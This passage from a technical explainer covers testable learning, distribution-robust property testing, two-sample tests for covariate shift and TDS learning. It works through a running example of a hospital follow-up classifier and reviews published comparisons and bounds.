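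Analysts can also use noise tests to choose an algorithm. They can start with the polynomial-time procedure for Massart noise and stop if it accepts. If it rejects, they can run the slower tester-learner pair from the previous section, which assumes only that the inputs are Gaussian. If that also rejects, the inputs are probably not Gaussian.

Each procedure certifies its own output whether or not its assumptions hold. A false assumption that passes its test therefore can't leave the analysts with an invalid method, whereas it can when they use a normality test to choose between a t-test and a rank test. If each procedure has at most a 1% chance of accepting a bad rule, the chance that the combined procedure returns one is at most 2%.

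A rejection by the first procedure is harder to interpret because the procedure tests the inputs and the noise together, so either assumption may have failed. If the second procedure then accepts, the noise is the more likely cause, but the inputs may still be non-Gaussian in a way that only the strip test detects.

### Accepting small violations

The guarantee that a test will accept covers only data that satisfy the assumption exactly, and real measurements never do. In the earlier example with 20 measurements, the tolerance for moments up to degree four was about 0.000003. If one patient in a million has a reading of 4 instead of an ordinary reading, the average fourth power rises by about 0.00025, which is 80 times the tolerance, yet no rule's error changes by more than one in a million. Given enough records to measure the moments that precisely, the test would reject nearly every real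 archive, so a rejection would give almost no information about whether the learner had failed.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives tests that must accept whenever the inputs are within a small total variation distance of the assumed distribution. The permitted distance is proportional to ε. Deciding whether the distribution itself is that close takes time exponential in d with existing methods. The paper's tester-learner pair for linear rules on Gaussian inputs runs in time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), compared with d^Õ(1/ε²) for the version without tolerance.

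They also replace the comparison of moments with upper limits on the averages of squared polynomials, which can exceed their Gaussian values by a constant factor. This leaves room for small violations. The learner's proof still works if the gap between the upper and lower sandwiching polynomials has a small average square under the Gaussian, because its average square on the data is then at most a constant factor larger.

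If some polynomial exceeds its limit, the algorithm removes outliers. Suppose a software error has set one reading to 3 and another to −3 in 50 of the hospital's 10,000 records. Neither value is unusual on its own, since about 27 readings of any one measurement normally lie beyond three standard deviations. But the difference between the two readings is 6, or 4.2 of its own standard deviations, and the 50 bad records raise the average eighth power of the difference to about six times its Gaussian value. Discarding every record whose difference is more than four standard deviations from zero removes all 50 bad records and, on average, fewer than one good one.

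The algorithm repeats this with whichever polynomial is furthest above its Gaussian value, and discards records only where they are far more common than the Gaussian predicts. This removes few good records, so the algorithm discards few records in total if the data are close to Gaussian. The same approach produces learners with an error of at most ε even when both inputs and labels are corrupted in a fraction of the records proportional to ε.

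Some harmless violations are large in total variation distance. Measurements rounded to two decimals are at distance 1 from a Gaussian, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the test will accept them. The test probably would accept them, because rounding barely changes the average of any low-degree polynomial.

### Accepting a whole family of distributions

Analysts may believe that their inputs are well behaved without being able to name a distribution. Moment matching doesn't work in this case, because it requires specific values to compare with. In *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces*, Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023) designed a universal tester-learner, which must accept every distribution in a large family.

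The main condition for belonging to the family is a Poincaré inequality, which requires the variance of any smooth function of the measurements to be at most a constant times the function's average squared slope. Two widely separated clusters of patients would violate it, because a function could be 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other, and change only in the empty space between them. Its variance would be large, but its slope would be zero for every patient. The family includes every suitably scaled distribution whose log-density curves downward at least as fast as some Gaussian's. If a conjecture about convex bodies is true, it also includes all suitably scaled log-concave distributions.

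The learner has to check that patients near the candidate's boundary are spread out in every direction along it. Let Z be the square of a weighted sum in one of these directions. An inequality of Paley and Zygmund implies that the fraction of patients for whom Z exceeds half its average is at least a quarter of the ratio (average of Z)² / (average of Z²). For a Gaussian, the ratio is 1/3, so the inequality guarantees at least one patient in twelve. If the average of Z² were three times as large, it would still guarantee one in 36. The test can therefore accept any average of Z² below a limit, whereas moment matching has to check for a particular value.

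The limit has to hold in every direction, and checking them one by one would take too long. Instead, the algorithm tries to write the difference between the two sides of the inequality as a sum of squares. If it succeeds, the difference can't be negative in any direction, so the limit holds. A polynomial-time optimisation method can search for this sum of squares, which always exists for distributions that satisfy a Poincaré inequality.

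The whole procedure takes polynomial time, but it guarantees only an error within a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. Gollakota and colleagues also have a version that reaches opt + ε and accepts all suitably scaled log-concave distributions. That version assumes Massart noise without testing for it, so its certificate is valid only if that assumption is true.

### Checking a property of a finished model

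The hospital may also want to check its finished classifier for some property. For example, it might require the classifier to be monotone, meaning that an extra risk factor never cancels a follow-up. The analysts can evaluate the classifier on any input, but violations matter only as far as they affect real patients. A classifier is ε-far from monotone if every monotone rule disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the patients.

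A property tester that assumes uniform inputs can therefore give a wrong answer when the real inputs are different. Chen and colleagues define a distribution-robust tester, which has three possible answers: accept, reject and abstain. With high probability, it must meet these conditions:

- If the classifier has the property, the tester accepts or abstains.
- If the classifier is ε-far from having the property, the tester rejects or abstains.
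- If the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the tester does not abstain.

A rejection here means that the classifier lacks the property, whereas in testable learning it means that an assumption about the data has failed. Here, a failed assumption can only lead to an abstention.

One way to build such a tester is to learn a monotone rule from the classifier's answers on uniformly random inputs, then compare the rule with the classifier on real patients. If they agree on all 90 randomly chosen patients, the analysts can be 99% confident that they disagree on fewer than 5% of all patients. The classifier is then close to monotone, whatever the input distribution. If they disagree often, the classifier may not be monotone, or the real patients may be unlike the inputs used for learning.

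To distinguish these cases, the analysts repeat the procedure with simulated uniform patients in place of the real ones. They reject the classifier if it fails on both groups and abstain if it fails only on the real patients. This works because whether a classifier is exactly monotone doesn't depend on who the patients are.

The table shows how many samples and classifier evaluations are needed when ε is fixed, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Inputs are assumed to be uniform in the first three rows and Gaussian in the last two.

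| Property of the classifier | Distribution assumed | Distribution-robust | Nothing assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags patients who meet every condition on a list (a conjunction) | Constant | Constant | d^(1/3) |
| Flags patients when one measurement falls in any of k ranges | Constant | Constant | At least √k |
| Monotone, with all inputs chosen in advance | √d | Between 2^(d^(1/4)) and 2^(√d) | 2^d |
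| Linear, with chosen inputs | Constant | At most d^(2/3) | d |
| Linear, with random labelled samples only | √d | At least d^(2/3) | d |

### Why the cost of robustness varies

For conjunctions, the robust tester is about as efficient as one that assumes uniform inputs. Each condition halves the share of uniform inputs that a conjunction flags, so one with five conditions flags only about 3%. If ε is 0.05, any longer conjunction is close to a rule that flags nobody, so the tester only has to consider short ones. If a long conjunction flags many real patients, the inputs are not uniform and the tester can abstain.

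Testing monotonicity takes many more evaluations. Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound by hiding violations in a few small regions that uniform inputs rarely reach but real patients often fall into. With a million features, a tester that assumes uniform inputs needs about 1,000 evaluations, while a robust one needs at least about 3 billion, ignoring constants. The robust tester may abstain whenever the inputs aren't uniform, but recognising this is itself resource-intensive. The bound applies to testers that choose all their inputs before seeing any answers. It is an open question whether a tester that adapts its choices could use only polynomially many evaluations in d.

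For linear rules, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* estimates a patient's distance from the classifier's boundary in two ways. The first multiplies Gaussian inputs by the classifier's answers and averages the results, which gives a vector perpendicular to the boundary if the classifier is linear. The second adds random Gaussian changes to the patient's measurements and measures how often the answer stays the same. If it stays the same 84% of the time, a linear boundary would be one standard deviation away.

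For a linear classifier, the two distances agree for every patient. If the classifier is ε-far from linear on the real patients, and few patients appear very close to the boundary, the average squared difference between the distances is at least on the order of ε³. The second condition is easy to check. The bound holds for any input distribution, so the tester doesn't need to establish that the inputs are Gaussian. It must still restrict the comparison to a region without extreme inputs, which would otherwise make the estimate too noisy. With 1,000 features, the robust tester needs about 100 evaluations, compared with 1,000 if nothing is assumed, again ignoring constants.

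The paper also found that the sample-based test in the last row of the table depends heavily on the exact Gaussian assumption. Suppose the inputs are still Gaussian, but the variance may be anywhere from 1 to 1.01 depending on the direction. For small enough ε, any test that works for all such distributions needs on the order of d^(2/3) labelled samples instead of √d. With a million features, that raises the requirement from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

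## Testing whether deployment inputs differ from training inputs

A certificate for a classifier covers only the population that supplied the training records. After deployment, the hospital also has measurements from new patients, usually long before anyone knows which of them needed follow-up. The analysts can compare these with the training measurements to look for covariate shift, but this comparison can't detect concept shift.

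The comparison is a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. The analysts should make four choices before they look at the new data:

- what to compare, such as the raw measurements, a shorter summary of them or the classifier's outputs
- which statistic measures the difference
- how many records to collect
- what false-alarm rate to accept

Suppose they take 2,000 old records that played no part in training and 2,000 new patients, and accept a false-alarm rate of 5%.

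### One measurement at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a single measurement between old and new patients. For every possible value, it finds the share of each group at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

If the analysts ran 20 independent KS tests at the 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so each measurement is tested at the 0.05/20 = 0.0025 level. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however the measurements are related, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

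The correction raises the gap needed for a rejection from 0.043 to 0.058. For a Gaussian measurement, a gap of 0.058 corresponds to a change in the average of about 0.15 standard deviations. Because these tests check one measurement at a time, they can't detect a change in how the measurements relate to one another.

### All the measurements together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It uses a kernel k, which gives two patients a similarity close to 1 if their measurements nearly match and close to 0 if they are far apart. For m old patients x and m′ new patients x′, the estimate is

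MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m′(m′ − 1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mm′)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out pairs of a patient with themselves. This is the average similarity within the old sample, plus the average within the new sample, minus twice the average between them. If the distributions are the same, the expected total is zero.

Suppose the 20 measurements are independent standard Gaussians and the kernel is exp(−distance²/40), where 40 is a typical squared distance between two patients. If one measurement's average rises by 0.5 standard deviations, the average similarity is about 0.386 within each group and 0.383 between them, so MMD² is 0.0044. If nothing had changed, the estimate would vary by about 0.0001 with 2,000 patients in each sample and by 0.0023 with 100, so the shift would be hard to distinguish from chance in the smaller samples.

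The analysts can get the threshold from a permutation test that shuffles the "old" and "new" markers among the 4,000 records.

The kernel's width determines which changes the test detects most easily. A common default bases it on the median distance between records. Kaleche (2026) argues in *How fine a change can moments see?* that the width should match the scale of the change the analyst is looking for. In 26 measurements on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts), the median best width was 1.12 times that scale.

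### A classifier that separates old from new

Analysts can also train a classifier, often called a domain classifier, to tell old patients from new ones. Here they train it on 1,000 patients from each sample and test it on the remaining 2,000. If nothing has changed, it can beat 50% accuracy only by luck.

Suppose it is right about 1,060 of the 2,000 patients, or 53%. The standard error of accuracy under random guessing is √(0.25/2,000) = 0.0112, so z = 0.03/0.0112 = 2.7. The one-sided p-value is about 0.004, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

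The analysts can convert the accuracy into a distance to judge whether such a small difference matters. As with fooling distance, the best possible classifier's accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, so an accuracy of 53% suggests a distance of at least 0.06. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses the same calculation to measure the shift that a classifier can detect. After allowing for sampling error, the analysts can be 95% confident only that the distance is at least 0.023. The accuracy doesn't give them an upper limit on the distance, because another classifier might separate the groups better.

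If the distance is exactly 0.06 and the labelling rule is unchanged, the hospital's error rate can change by at most 6 percentage points. The actual change depends on which patients became more common. The follow-up classifier in the earlier example did worse on patients over seventy, so if their share rises from 10% to 16%, its error rate rises from 6.6% to 8.2%. If the extra patients are ones it classifies accurately, its error rate falls.

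High accuracy doesn't prove harm either. A rule based on the third decimal can separate rounded readings from unrounded ones almost perfectly, but the rounding doesn't harm the hospital's classifier.

### The model's own outputs

The hospital's classifier already reduces each patient's 20 measurements to a single total, so the analysts can run one KS test on these totals at the 5% level, without a Bonferroni correction. For a neural network with ten classes, they would compare each of the ten output probabilities at the 0.5% level. The old outputs should come from held-out records, because a model's predictions are often more confident on its training records.

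This method, called black box shift detection, has a theoretical basis when only the class proportions change. If the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes, any change in those proportions also changes the distribution of its outputs.

Other shifts can leave the outputs unchanged. Suppose a kidney reading hardly varied among the training patients, so the classifier gives it no weight. If the hospital opens a dialysis unit, many new patients may have extreme kidney readings and need follow-up. The classifier could miss these patients while the distribution of its totals stays the same.

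### Comparisons of the tests

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, and made adversarial changes (small edits designed to fool a classifier). They applied most of these changes at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. Each experiment used five random splits of the data and a 5% significance level.

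The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts. The autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, was untrained.

| What the test compared | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's output probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
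| Autoencoder's summary, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the classifier's own outputs worked best overall, even for shifts that the theory doesn't cover. Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction applied to them is strict. The domain classifier did badly with few images because it needs half of them for training. Detection also depended heavily on the shift. Even with 10,000 images, the KS test on outputs detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

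These averages reflect the mix of shifts that Rabanser and colleagues chose, and later comparisons give different rankings. *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026) compared 36 methods on simulated data with up to 50 variables and 1,000 records. Most earlier comparisons came from researchers proposing a new method, but this one did not. Methods based on distances between records were best at detecting changed averages, Ball divergence was best for changed variances, and methods that link each record to its near neighbours were best for changed correlations. A domain classifier based on nearest neighbours was among the weakest overall.

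*ASK-NN* (2026) found a similar reversal on high-dimensional Gaussian data. MMD and Hotelling's test, a classical test of averages, were best when the average changed, but the paper's own nearest-neighbour test was best when the variance changed.

Analysts who don't know what kind of shift to expect can combine tests. Stolte and colleagues found sets of four to six methods in which at least one was nearly as good as the best available in 90% to 95% of their scenarios. Running five tests requires another Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance level of each test to 1%. None of the methods that Stolte and colleagues tried on labelled data was good at detecting a change in the labelling rule.

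### What goes wrong at production scale

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, first repeated part of the 2018 study. Their detection rates for three of its methods differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then tested five methods on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, where most of them work. They left the inputs unchanged and altered an artificial label they had added to each row, so the detection rates below are for inputs and labels together.

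KS tests on each column raised an alarm in every batch, including those with no altered labels. Two columns held identification numbers, and the old and new samples came from different parts of the data. The resulting gap of about 0.20 in those columns hid the gap of about 0.06 that the altered labels caused. Pullu and colleagues did not test whether the identification columns or the sampling method caused the larger gap. Analysts can guard against both problems by dropping such columns and drawing both samples the same way. For example, if the hospital compares a year of old records with one weekend of new ones, it may detect only the difference between weekdays and weekends.

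The best method was a fast approximation of MMD that uses averages of random wave functions instead of comparing every pair of rows. When 5% to 10% of the labels had changed, it detected the change in 80% of the affected batches and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. When fewer than 0.6% had changed, it detected nothing. Each scenario was run only once, so these rates are imprecise.

The threshold also affects the false-alarm rate. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a toolbox in which some methods flag a shift when a distance passes a preset limit. The false-alarm rate of such a limit is unknown until someone measures it on unshifted data. Pullu and colleagues set the MMD threshold from batches without altered labels. Their preset limit for another distance raised false alarms in about 10% of unaltered batches.

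### Why more features reduce power

Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier work showing that kernel tests lose power as the number of features grows. In the Gaussian example, if one measurement's average still rises by 0.5 standard deviations but each record has 2,000 measurements instead of 20, the shift is a much smaller part of the typical distance between patients. With a kernel width matched to that distance, MMD² falls by a factor of about 100. The random variation in the estimate falls by a factor of only 10, so the hospital needs about ten times as many patients in each sample to detect the same shift equally well.

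KS tests lose less power in this case. The Bonferroni threshold drops from 0.0025 to 0.000025, which the hospital can offset with about 70% more patients. But if the same overall shift is spread evenly over all 2,000 measurements, each moves by only 0.011 standard deviations, and the KS tests need far more patients than MMD, which responds to the overall size of the shift.

Reducing the data to a few numbers before testing restores power if the summary preserves the shift. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct a shift that a given summary hides. The choice of summary matters greatly for detecting adversarial changes. In the 2018 study, the KS test on classifier outputs detected these changes 83% of the time with 1,000 images. In Pullu and colleagues' repetition, KS tests on raw CIFAR-10 pixels never detected them, because the changes barely affect the distribution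 of any single pixel.

### Too many records or too few

Like the earlier drift test, a two-sample test will detect harmless differences if it has enough records. With a million patients in each sample, a drift of about 0.0065 standard deviations is enough to reach the corrected KS threshold but would change the share of patients flagged by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Real data usually contain such differences. Rabanser and colleagues found that MNIST's original training and test sets differ, although users generally treat them as random draws from one source. Handwritten sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

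With few records, the same test can miss a shift that does serious harm. Suppose the hospital has only 50 new patients, and the share over seventy has risen from 10% to 30%, which raises the classifier's error from 6.6% to 11.8%. The largest gap between the true age distributions is 0.20, but the corrected KS test detects a shift only when the observed gap is at least 0.26, so it would usually miss this one.

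The analysts can again set a limit on the shift they will tolerate. *USAD* (2026) recommends closeness testing, in which the null hypothesis is that the shift is within this limit. With few records, the inputs will usually pass a closeness test but fail an equivalence test.

The example of a harmless shift in *USAD* also shows how hard it is to set the limit. The paper treats CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of CIFAR-like photographs, as benign. Its two statistics flagged fewer than 10% of batches from that collection and every batch of adversarial images. But Recht and colleagues, who created CIFAR-10.1, found that classifiers lost accuracy on fresh images, so the shift may be harmful.

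### Separating harmful from harmless shift

The most reliable way to measure harm is to label a random sample of new cases. With 500 labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

Rabanser and colleagues instead propose labelling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original model does badly on them, the shift may be harmful. This finds problems using few labels, but it can exaggerate how serious they are. Suppose the domain classifier picks out 10% of new patients, and the follow-up classifier errs on 30% of those. If it still errs on 8% of the others, its overall error is only 10.2%.

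Some methods try to estimate harm without new labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues (2024), which trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. At the hospital, the second model could learn that errors are more common among patients over seventy. Its average predicted error would then rise if more of these patients arrived, but not if the software rounded their readings. The method works only if the labelling rule is unchanged and the old records include patients like the new ones.

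Another method, Detectron (Ginsberg et al., 2023), trains classifiers to agree with the original model on familiar data and disagree with it on the new sample. Doing both is hard if the new data resemble the old, so classifiers that do both easily suggest that the inputs differ. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) chose Detectron because it performs best with fewer than 100 samples.

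*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to prior-fitted networks, which are models for tables that read labelled records as part of their input and need no further training. Its method, CALD, briefly adjusts the last part of the network to answer correctly on a set of old labelled records while disagreeing with the network's original answers on the new batch. If the batch is familiar, these two goals conflict and the loss on the old records stays high, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

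To set the threshold, CALD repeats the procedure on K batches known to come from the old distribution. At a nominal 5% level, its false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for K = 99. This guarantee applies only to batches with no shift, so it doesn't limit alarms from harmless shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues report that, on 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and had the best tradeoff on harmless ones. But they chose a setting for each dataset using examples of known shifts, which a hospital wouldn't have, and the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover that procedure. Their proof that the loss falls applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

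### Finding what moved

KS tests with a Bonferroni correction also show which measurements changed. The chance of flagging even one unchanged measurement is at most 5%, so the analysts can investigate every flagged measurement.

But a single cause can change many measurements. If the new patients are older, their blood pressure, weight and kidney readings may all differ from those of earlier patients. If a faulty cuff adds 10 points to every blood pressure reading, only blood pressure changes, and it no longer has its usual relationship to the other measurements. To distinguish these cases, the analysts need to test whether blood pressure has changed among patients whose other measurements are similar. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compares tests of this kind with its own framework, which looks for groups of patients for whom a model has become less accurate and tests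 separately whether changed inputs or changed outcomes are responsible.

The analysts can also look at the patients that the domain classifier labels as new with the highest confidence. Rabanser and colleagues first noticed the leaning sixes in MNIST this way.

### Measuring the two kinds of shift

With labels from both periods, analysts can try to measure covariate shift and concept shift separately. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that existing definitions leave concept shift undefined for inputs that were absent from the old data. For example, if a hospital had no patients over ninety in the earlier period, its old data don't determine how the old rule would have labelled them.

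Chen and Xia measure covariate shift by optimal transport, which moves patients' measurements as little as possible to turn the old population into the new one. The average distance moved is the size of the shift, apart from a small adjustment that makes the solution unique. Rounding readings to two decimals hardly affects this measure, although a domain classifier could easily detect the rounding. The solution also pairs old patients with similar new ones, and the average difference between their labels measures concept shift. For suitably smooth models and losses, the two measures together limit how much the error can rise.

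The usual estimate of the transport distance is far too high when there are many features, because even two samples from the same distribution have few close matches. The excess shrinks roughly like m^(−1/d), where m is the number of records and d is the number of features, so with 20 features, halving it takes about a million times as many records. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and measuring the distance between the halves, which is due to chance alone. They subtract the average square of these distances from the average square of the distances between halves of the old sample and halves of the new one, then take the square root.

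The method was tested on data from a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes, using a model trained on 60 enzyme families and evaluated on 120 others. The estimated error limit broadly followed the actual error, and most of the difficulty appeared to come from concept shift. On a harder image task, the limit still rose and fell with the error but was much too high.

Random label noise can inflate the concept-shift estimate. Suppose the hospital's labelling rule hasn't changed, but 10% of labels in each period are wrong at random. Even if the patients in every pair have identical measurements, their labels will differ 18% of the time, and the estimated concept shift will be 0.18. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this excess, but the limit depends on how noisy the labels are, which the hospital would have to estimate separately.

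## Certifying a classifier on unlabelled deployment inputs

A two-sample test can show that the hospital's new patients differ from its old ones, but it doesn't show how often the classifier errs on them. To limit that error without labels from the new patients, the analysts can start from a bound in the theory of domain adaptation, which studies learning from one population for use on another:

deployment error ≤ training error + discrepancy + λ

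The training error is the classifier's error rate on the population that supplied the training records. The discrepancy measures how far the inputs have changed. For each pair of rules in the class, the analysts compare how often the two rules disagree on old patients with how often they disagree on new ones, and the discrepancy is the largest difference over all pairs. As before, λ is the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule achieves.

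Suppose the classifier errs on 8% of old patients, the discrepancy is 0.05, and the rule that achieves λ errs on 1% of old patients and 2% of new ones. The classifier and this rule disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 9% of old patients. The discrepancy adds at most 5 percentage points, so they disagree on at most 14% of new patients. The classifier can err on a new patient only if it disagrees with the rule or the rule is wrong, so its deployment error is at most 14% + 2% = 16%. This is the sum of its error on old patients (8%), the discrepancy (5%) and λ (3%).

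### Why λ cannot be estimated

Held-out records give the training error. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy, and the number needed depends on how rich the class of classifiers is. However, the discrepancy is hard to compute. Klivans and colleagues report that all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

Estimating λ requires labels from deployment. The training labels give only a lower bound, since λ is at least the lowest training error in the class. If new guidance reverses every label in deployment, λ rises to 1 while the training data and the unlabelled deployment inputs stay the same.

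λ can be large even if the labelling rule never changes. Suppose younger patients need follow-up when their blood pressure is above average, and older patients when it is below average. The training population contains only younger patients and the deployment population only older ones, with Gaussian readings in both. A linear rule can be perfect on the training population, but it is then wrong about every deployment patient. Any other linear rule's error rates on the two populations also add up to 1, so λ is 1.

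One common approach reduces the discrepancy by giving more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that this can increase λ by any amount. Suppose the old records have the wrong label for every patient over ninety. These patients make up 2% of the old population and 50% of the new one, and nothing else has changed. A correct rule disagrees with 2% of the old labels and none of the new ones, so λ is 0.02, while the discrepancy can be as large as 0.48. If the analysts reweight the old records so that patients over ninety count for half, the discrepancy falls to zero and λ rises to 0.50. The bound is no better than before, but the analysts can no longer detect the problem.

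### Accepting or rejecting the new patients as a whole

Because the discrepancy is so hard to compute, Klivans and colleagues defined a task that avoids computing it. In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), the learner receives labelled training records and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the deployment inputs as a whole or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

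- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier's deployment error is at most ε in the realizable setting, and at most a constant times λ, plus ε, in the agnostic setting.
- Completeness: if the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

In the realizable setting, one rule in the class labels both populations perfectly, so λ is zero. Without distribution shift, held-out labels are enough to check a classifier in this setting. With shift and no deployment labels, analysts need a certificate even when a perfect rule exists.

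The definition doesn't restrict the deployment inputs, but the efficient algorithms need the training inputs to follow a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian. The hospital would also have to check this, and Klivans and colleagues note that a tester-learner pair could do so as part of the same procedure.

The learner may accept inputs that a two-sample test would reject, as long as its classifier is accurate on them. If the learner rejects, the inputs have probably changed, but the classifier may still be accurate.

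### Matching moments

One way to build a TDS learner is to run the moment test from testable learning on the new patients, with the training distribution as the reference. If the test passes, the analysts fit a polynomial to the old patients' labels by least squares and classify each new patient by the polynomial's sign.

The proof must then show that a polynomial fitted to old patients also works on new ones, and it does this using squared differences. The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average is the same in any two populations whose moments match up to twice the polynomials' degree. The average absolute difference can still differ between such populations. For example, let x be either standard Gaussian or the three-valued reading from earlier (0, √3 or −√3). The squared difference between x² and 1 averages 2 in both cases, but the absolute difference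 averages 0.97 in the Gaussian case and 1.33 in the other.

The proof again uses two sandwiching polynomials, one above the true rule and one below, but now their squared difference must be small on average. On old patients, the fitted polynomial is close to the true rule, and therefore to the lower polynomial. Because the moments match, it is also close to the lower polynomial on new patients. The gap between the lower and upper polynomials stays small there too, so the true rule, which lies between them, is close to the fitted polynomial. Wherever the fitted polynomial has the wrong sign, it is at least 1 away from the correct label, so this can't happen for many new patients.

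In the agnostic setting, the theorem limits the error to 32λ + ε. If λ is 0.02, this bound is more than 64%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin. Stavropoulos describes a later version with a limit of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class.

### Counting the patients in doubt

The analysts can also count the new patients whose labels the training records leave in doubt. Suppose each patient has two measurements, the labels are perfect, and the true boundary is a line through the average patient. The training records determine the angle of this line to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees). The possible lines sweep out two opposite wedges, each 0.1 radians wide. Outside these wedges, all the candidate rules agree, and the true rule is one of them, so the classifier can err only inside the wedges, which form the disagreement region.

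Under a Gaussian distribution, the wedges contain 0.2/(2π), or about 3%, of all patients. If 35 of 1,000 new patients fall inside them, the analysts can be 95% confident that the true share, and therefore the classifier's error, is below 5%, so they accept. If 200 fall inside, they reject, because they can't tell from the measurements how many of those 200 the classifier gets wrong, which could be anywhere from none to all.

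New patients can differ from old ones in any way that doesn't put more of them in the wedges. For example, if the hospital admits many patients with extreme readings far from the boundary, a two-sample test may reject while the TDS learner accepts.

With more measurements, the same uncertainty about the boundary's direction affects more patients. With 20 measurements, an uncertainty of 0.05 radians puts about 17% of patients with Gaussian measurements in doubt. To bring this back to 3%, the analysts must know the direction to within about 0.009 radians. For rules with a cutoff of zero, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues needs on the order of (d/ε)^1.5 labelled training records and d/ε + 1/ε² unlabelled new patients, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 measurements and ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 records and 800 new patients, ignoring constant factors.

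This count stops being useful for rules that flag very few patients. Suppose the true rule flags a patient when a weighted sum of the 20 measurements exceeds √20, or about 4.5, where the squares of the weights add up to 1. Only about one Gaussian patient in 250,000 is flagged, so the 10,000 training records probably contain no flagged patient and give almost no information about the weights. Almost half of all patients are therefore in doubt, because each of them would be flagged under some choice of weights.

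Combining the two methods solves this. If nearly all the training labels are the same, the learner predicts that label for everyone and uses moments to check that the new patients' readings are not too extreme in any direction. If the fourth power of every weighted sum averages 3 among the new patients, as it does under a Gaussian, at most 3/400 of them can have a sum above √20. Predicting that nobody needs follow-up is then wrong for at most 0.75% of new patients, whichever weights are correct.

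### What certification costs

The table gives running times for TDS learning.

| Rules | Training inputs | Setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces with a cutoff of zero | Log-concave, standardised and uncorrelated | Agnostic | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Halfspaces with any cutoff | Gaussian | Realizable | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Halfspaces with any cutoff | Gaussian, or uniform over binary features | Agnostic | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
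| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over binary features | Agnostic | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | Realizable | At least 2^Ω(d) |
| Monotone rules | Uniform over binary features | Realizable | At least 2^Ω(d) |

*Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) presents a faster method for noiseless rules that flag a patient when k weighted sums are all positive. It uses the training labels to make a short list of candidate rules with low training error, then compares them with one another on the new patients. At least one candidate is close to the true rule on the new patients, so if every pair of candidates agrees on nearly all of these patients, every candidate has low error on them. In effect, this computes the discrepancy among the plausible rules only. The power of d in the running time no longer depends on k or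 ε, although the time is still exponential in a polynomial of k/ε.

Their algorithms assume that each label makes up at least a fraction ε of the training data. They prove that without this assumption, no polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm can do TDS learning, even for a single halfspace. If one label is very rare, the new patients may include a group far out in the one direction the training data didn't reveal, which is hard to find.

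For convex sets and monotone rules, every TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training records or deployment inputs when d is large. With 1,000 features, that is about a trillion. To see why, suppose the new patients come from the list of a million random points used in the testable-learning lower bound, and the true rule again flags the convex hull of a random half of the points. The hull contains almost none of the Gaussian distribution, so every training label is "no follow-up". A few hundred new patients look Gaussian, so the learner has to accept them. But half of them need follow-up, and the learner can't tell from the data which half.

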